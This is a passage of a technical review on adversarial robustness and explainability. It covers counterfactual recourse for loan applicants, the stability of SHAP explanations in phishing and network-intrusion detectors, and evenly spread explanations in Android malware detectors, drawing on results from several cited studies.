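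If a model approves anyone, every refused applicant has valid recourse in theory, because an approved person's profile is a counterfactual. A long enough search could find it, though the change might be far too large to be useful. Krishna and colleagues report that the gap in the size of the required changes looked similar when they allowed more search steps, but they do not say whether validity recovered. They conclude that robust models make the search computationally demanding, which is a weaker claim than saying that recourse disappears.

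### Is cheap recourse worth having?

An easy change suggested by a fragile model may be an adversarial example. Suppose an applicant opens a second savings account and the bank's model switches to approval because of a quirk in its training data. The applicant gets the loan but is no more likely to repay it, and the same change may stop working once the bank retrains its model. Removing such suggestions makes recourse harder on average, but they would not have improved the applicant's finances. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that current methods often produce recourse that resembles adversarial examples.

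*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to define the connection between counterfactuals and adversarial examples precisely. Freiesleben defines adversarial examples as counterfactuals that the model misclassifies, while Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that the two coincide under certain conditions. On Freiesleben's definition, telling good recourse from bad requires knowing the right decision for a hypothetical applicant. Researchers therefore usually measure plausibility, which is how closely the changed profile resembles real members of the desired class, such as people who repaid their loans. Plausibility is an imperfect substitute because an applicant can come to resemble people who repay without becoming better able to repay.

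Senthilkumar (2024), in *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared the plausibility of counterfactuals from ordinary and robust networks, using handwritten digits and California Housing, a tabular dataset with eight features. Two kinds of counterfactual were generated for each network. The search for the first kind stopped as soon as the network gave the new class a probability above 0.5. The search for the second continued until further changes hardly improved the score, which shows what the network has learned as typical of the class. Implausibility is a counterfactual's average distance from the 100 nearest real examples of the new class, so lower is better. The table reports robust accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.2.

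| Data | Training budget | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Implausibility at the boundary | Implausibility of typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 98.1 | 0.2 | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| | 0.05 | 98.3 | 6.2 | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| | 0.1 | 98.4 | 29.8 | 0.411 | 0.236 |
| | 0.3 | 96.9 | 65.3 | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing | 0 | 85.7 | 21.7 | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| | 0.05 | 84.0 | 35.0 | 1.39 | 2.63 |
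| | 0.1 | 81.0 | 57.2 | 1.22 | 2.88 |
| | 0.3 | 77.1 | 64.7 | 1.20 | 2.76 |

On the digits, robust training made both kinds of counterfactual more plausible. On the housing data, it made counterfactuals at the boundary more plausible but moved those representing typical class members further from real houses. Senthilkumar suggests that robust training pushed the network's representation of each class away from the data. A change small enough to leave an image recognisable can also greatly alter what a row of a table describes.

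For recourse, the boundary result matters more, because applicants usually want to know the smallest change that would get them approved. Plausibility may improve there because the robust model requires a larger change. If its boundary lies further from the refused applicants, a counterfactual just across it tends to look more like the approved ones. The thesis does not report these distances, so it does not show how much plausibility improved for each unit of extra distance.

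### Robust in some directions and open in others

The ε bound covers changes to every feature, but applicants can change only some of them, so a more robust model can still require a smaller change for recourse. Suppose one model gives income and age a weight of 1 each, and an applicant scores −0.4. Raising both features by 0.2 would flip the decision, but the applicant cannot change their age, so income has to rise by 0.4. A second model gives income a weight of 2 and age a weight of 0, and scores the same applicant at −0.6. Its refusal is more robust because no ℓ∞ change below 0.3 flips it, yet income has to rise by only 0.3.

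Counterfactual training, the method of Altmeyer and colleagues, tries to produce models like the second one. It searches for counterfactuals throughout training and minimises

$$L(x,y)+\lambda_1\big[\,s(x')-s(x^+)\,\big]+\lambda_2\,L(x_{\text{adv}},y)+\lambda_3R$$

The first term is the usual loss. In the second term, s is the score for the desired class, x′ is a counterfactual the search has found, and x⁺ is a real member of that class. Minimising this term lowers the counterfactual's score and raises the real example's, so later searches have to end closer to real data. The third term adds adversarial training with little extra computation, because x_adv is an intermediate point of the same search, saved while every feature had changed by less than ε. R keeps the scores from growing without limit. For a feature that people cannot change, such as age, the method ignores any difference between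 x′ and x⁺, which should make the model rely less on that feature.

The trained networks were much more robust to attack than ordinary ones. The table shows how recourse changed on the four real-world tabular datasets. Costs are averages over valid recourse only.

| Data | Change in implausibility | Change in cost, age fixed | Valid recourse, ordinary (%) | Valid recourse, counterfactual training (%) |
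|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | no clear change | no clear change | 99 | 70 |
| California Housing | −11% | −44% | 100 | 100 |
| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 100 | 74 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100 | 97 |

On two datasets, more robust networks gave recourse that was more plausible and required smaller changes, whereas Krishna and colleagues found that more robust networks required larger changes. The averages for Adult and credit card default are less reliable because over a quarter of the searches failed for the new networks, and the people left out may be those who would need the largest changes. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that longer searches can raise validity.

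It is unclear whether reduced reliance on age explains the lower recourse costs. On the credit card data, the trained network did not use age at all, yet recourse cost rose. On Give Me Some Credit, recourse cost fell by two thirds even though sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71, and accuracy on unaltered data also dropped substantially. Training with the adversarial term but without the counterfactual one still improved plausibility on the tabular data, so robust training can help recourse outside image classification.

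Other methods train directly for recourse. *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* (2020) adapts adversarial training for the opposite purpose, making a model responsive to changes that applicants can make to gain approval. This gave more people recourse without noticeably reducing accuracy or making the model more brittle. The method also guarantees, with high probability, that recourse exists, provided future applicants resemble those in the training data. For tree-based models, *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports a similar gain without a loss of accuracy. A bank could try to make its model resist changes in features that are irrelevant or easy to misreport, while keeping it responsive to real improvements in income or debt. Standard adversarial training cannot make this distinction because an ℓ∞ budget treats every feature alike.

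### Explaining security alerts

In network security, the attacker is usually the one who wants to change the decision. A counterfactual that requires only small changes to a phishing website shows how to get past the detector, so defenders don't want one to exist. The explanation is for a security analyst, who has to decide whether an alert is real and how to respond. The ε bound therefore helps the defender, and the remaining concern is whether the analyst's explanations stay the same under attack.

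Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested this on phishing websites and three network traffic datasets: UNSW-NB15, NF-ToN-IoT (traffic from connected devices) and HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic). They compared random forest and XGBoost, two models that combine many decision trees. A random forest averages trees trained separately, while XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

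Their robustness index is the average accuracy under attack over all ℓ∞ budgets up to a maximum, here 0.3 standard deviations of each feature:

$$\text{RI}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\text{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

For explanations, they measured D(ε), the average change in a feature's SHAP value under an attack with budget ε, and defined the explainability stability index as

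$$\text{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{D(\varepsilon)}{D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

The table gives the robustness index under two attacks. The stability index is for the first of them, ZOO.

| Data | Model | Accuracy (%) | RI, ZOO | RI, Square Attack | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | random forest | 97.7 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.287 |
| | XGBoost | 98.1 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 |
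| UNSW-NB15 | random forest | 96.4 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.142 |
| | XGBoost | 97.4 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | random forest | 99.8 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.214 |
| | XGBoost | 99.8 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | random forest | 99.8 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.140 |
| | XGBoost | 99.9 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 |

Measurement error makes XGBoost look almost invulnerable to ZOO on three datasets and more robust than the random forest on all four. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing each feature slightly and measuring how the output responds, but a tree's output can change only when a feature crosses a threshold. If one threshold is a web address length of 54 characters, slightly changing the standardised length within the range below 54 has no effect, so ZOO estimates a slope of zero and moves in an essentially random direction. Square Attack needs no slope because it makes random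 changes and keeps those that help. It lowered XGBoost's index on the phishing data from 0.980 to 0.362. Giving ZOO more queries or ten times as many steps did not help it on that dataset, and over five repetitions the average gap between the attacks was between 0.53 and 0.58 on each of the four datasets.

### Which model has steadier explanations?

XGBoost had the lower stability index on all four datasets, and Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that an attack too weak to change its predictions can still mislead an analyst. The index alone does not establish this, because it measures how early the SHAP values drift, not how far. The index is 0.5 if drift grows in proportion to the attack's budget, and close to 0 if drift reaches its final level almost immediately, even if that level is too small for an analyst to notice.

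Under Square Attack on the encrypted traffic, XGBoost's SHAP values drifted roughly ten times as much as the random forest's, but XGBoost got the better index (0.176 against 0.093) because its drift grew more gradually. The tenfold difference is not a fair comparison, since XGBoost's SHAP values are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probabilities. Under the same attack, the random forest had the better index on phishing and UNSW-NB15, and the two models were about equal on NF-ToN-IoT.

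Comparing only which features rank highest avoids the difference in units. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) compared the top five features for detectors of attacks on connected devices. It used the same overlap measure as Ladner and Althoff, which is 1 for identical lists. After very small changes to the input, the average overlap was 0.91 for the random forest and 0.81 for XGBoost, and it fell for every model as the changes grew. This supports the claim that random forests have steadier explanations, at least on this kind of traffic.

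None of these comparisons varies robustness while keeping the type of model fixed. Rajhans and Khawarev did retrain their tree models on data that included attacked examples. On the phishing data, retraining raised XGBoost's robustness index under Square Attack from 0.372 to 0.755 and lowered its accuracy on clean data by only 0.1 percentage points, but it made the random forest slightly less robust. They did not report the stability index after retraining, so the effect of robust training on the explanations is unknown.

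The attacks also changed each feature independently, which may have produced impossible records. For example, the number of bytes in a network connection depends on the number of packets. A real attacker has to keep such features consistent, so the models may be harder to evade in practice than in these tests.

### Evenly spread explanations in malware detectors

Real attackers often prefer to change a few features completely instead of changing all of them slightly. An attacker can add unused permissions or code that never runs to a malicious Android app, but removing the features that make it suspicious might break it. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), Melis, Scalas and colleagues studied such attacks on detectors based on Drebin, which records which of more than a million features an app has.

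Limiting the number of features an attacker can add is an ℓ1 constraint, and the dual of the ℓ1 norm is the ℓ∞ norm. The harm therefore depends on the detector's largest weights, and the best defence is to spread the weight evenly. For example, if a detector labels an app malicious when its score is zero or more, and a malicious app scores 2, an attacker can evade detection by adding three features with weights of −1. If all weights must be between −0.25 and 0.25 and the app still scores 2, the attacker needs at least nine features.

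Whereas ℓ∞ training favours short explanations, resistance to these sparse attacks leads to long ones in which no feature stands out. Melis and colleagues measured how evenly an explanation r spreads relevance over m features, for example with

$$\mathcal E=\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sum_i|r_i|}{\max_i|r_i|}$$

This is 1 if four features have equal relevance and 0.25 if one of the four has all of it.

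One malicious app in the study sent text messages to premium-rate numbers. When an ordinary nonlinear detector classified it, the ten most relevant features each accounted for between 3.5% and 10.4% of the relevance, or about 62% in total. For a linear detector with capped weights, the top ten each accounted for between 3.4% and 3.5%, or about 34% in total. An analyst who reads only ten features therefore sees about a third of the reasons for the second detector's decision and can tell almost nothing about which matter most. On average, attackers had to add more than 20 features to an app to evade the capped detector, but it was slightly worse at detecting unaltered malware.

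Melis and colleagues also tested whether evenness predicts robustness across individual malicious apps. The table gives the correlation within each detector, using a second measure of evenness. The explanations come from Integrated Gradients, which for the linear detectors equals the gradient multiplied by the input. Drebin is also the name of a dataset here, with apps from 2010 to 2012, and the Tesseract apps date from 2014 to 2016.

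| Detector | Drebin | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Same, with capped weights | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Nonlinear support vector machine | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The plain gradient was not a reliable guide to robustness. It is the same for every app in the linear detectors, and its correlation with robustness in the nonlinear detector was 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract.

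The correlations for the linear detectors are less informative than they look, because they may only mean that apps with evenly spread explanations tend to start with higher scores. An attacker who adds the most harmless-looking features lowers every app's score by roughly the same amount, so apps differ in robustness mainly because their starting scores differ. The capped detector is better evidence that spreading the weights protects a model, because robustness rose when its training changed.

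Evenness is also a poor guide outside this setting. Melis and colleagues limit their measures of it to sparse attacks on features that are either present or absent. For the ℓ∞ attacks that Rajhans and Khawarev used on network traffic, the same reasoning about norms would favour a linear detector with a few large weights. A defender therefore has to know which kind of attack to expect before choosing a detector.

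### Do explanations help an attacker?

An attacker can use an explanation of which features mattered to decide which ones to change first. Melis and colleagues describe work by Rosenberg and colleagues that did this with a malware classifier. A counterfactual explanation reveals more, because it specifies a change that flips the decision.

How much explanations help an attacker depends on what the attacker already has. Someone with a copy of the model can compute its gradients without explanations. Someone who can query the model freely and see its scores also needs little help, since Square Attack used no explanations and at most 150 queries per attempt in the tests by Rajhans and Khawarev. Even an attack that used only the final labels lowered XGBoost's robustness index on phishing to 0.653. Withholding explanations is therefore a weak defence for a model that anyone can query. Explanations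 should matter most to an attacker who gets only a few answers, for example because the operator limits queries or each attempt risks discovery.

Defenders can use explanations too. Fidel and colleagues detected adversarial examples from the SHAP values of a network's internal layers. An attacker who knows about such a detector could try to change the prediction while keeping the explanation normal, so the detector's usefulness depends on how hard the explanations are to manipulate.

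A security team can limit the risk by showing explanations only to its own analysts. A bank has less choice, because advice on how to get approved is useless unless the applicant sees it, and the applicant has the most to gain from misreporting a feature. If the bank checks income against tax records but does not verify the stated purpose of a loan, an applicant could do little to exploit advice to raise their income, but advice to state a different purpose would encourage them to lie. Making the model insensitive to the stated purpose would remove both that advice and the applicant's ability to change the decision by lying about it.
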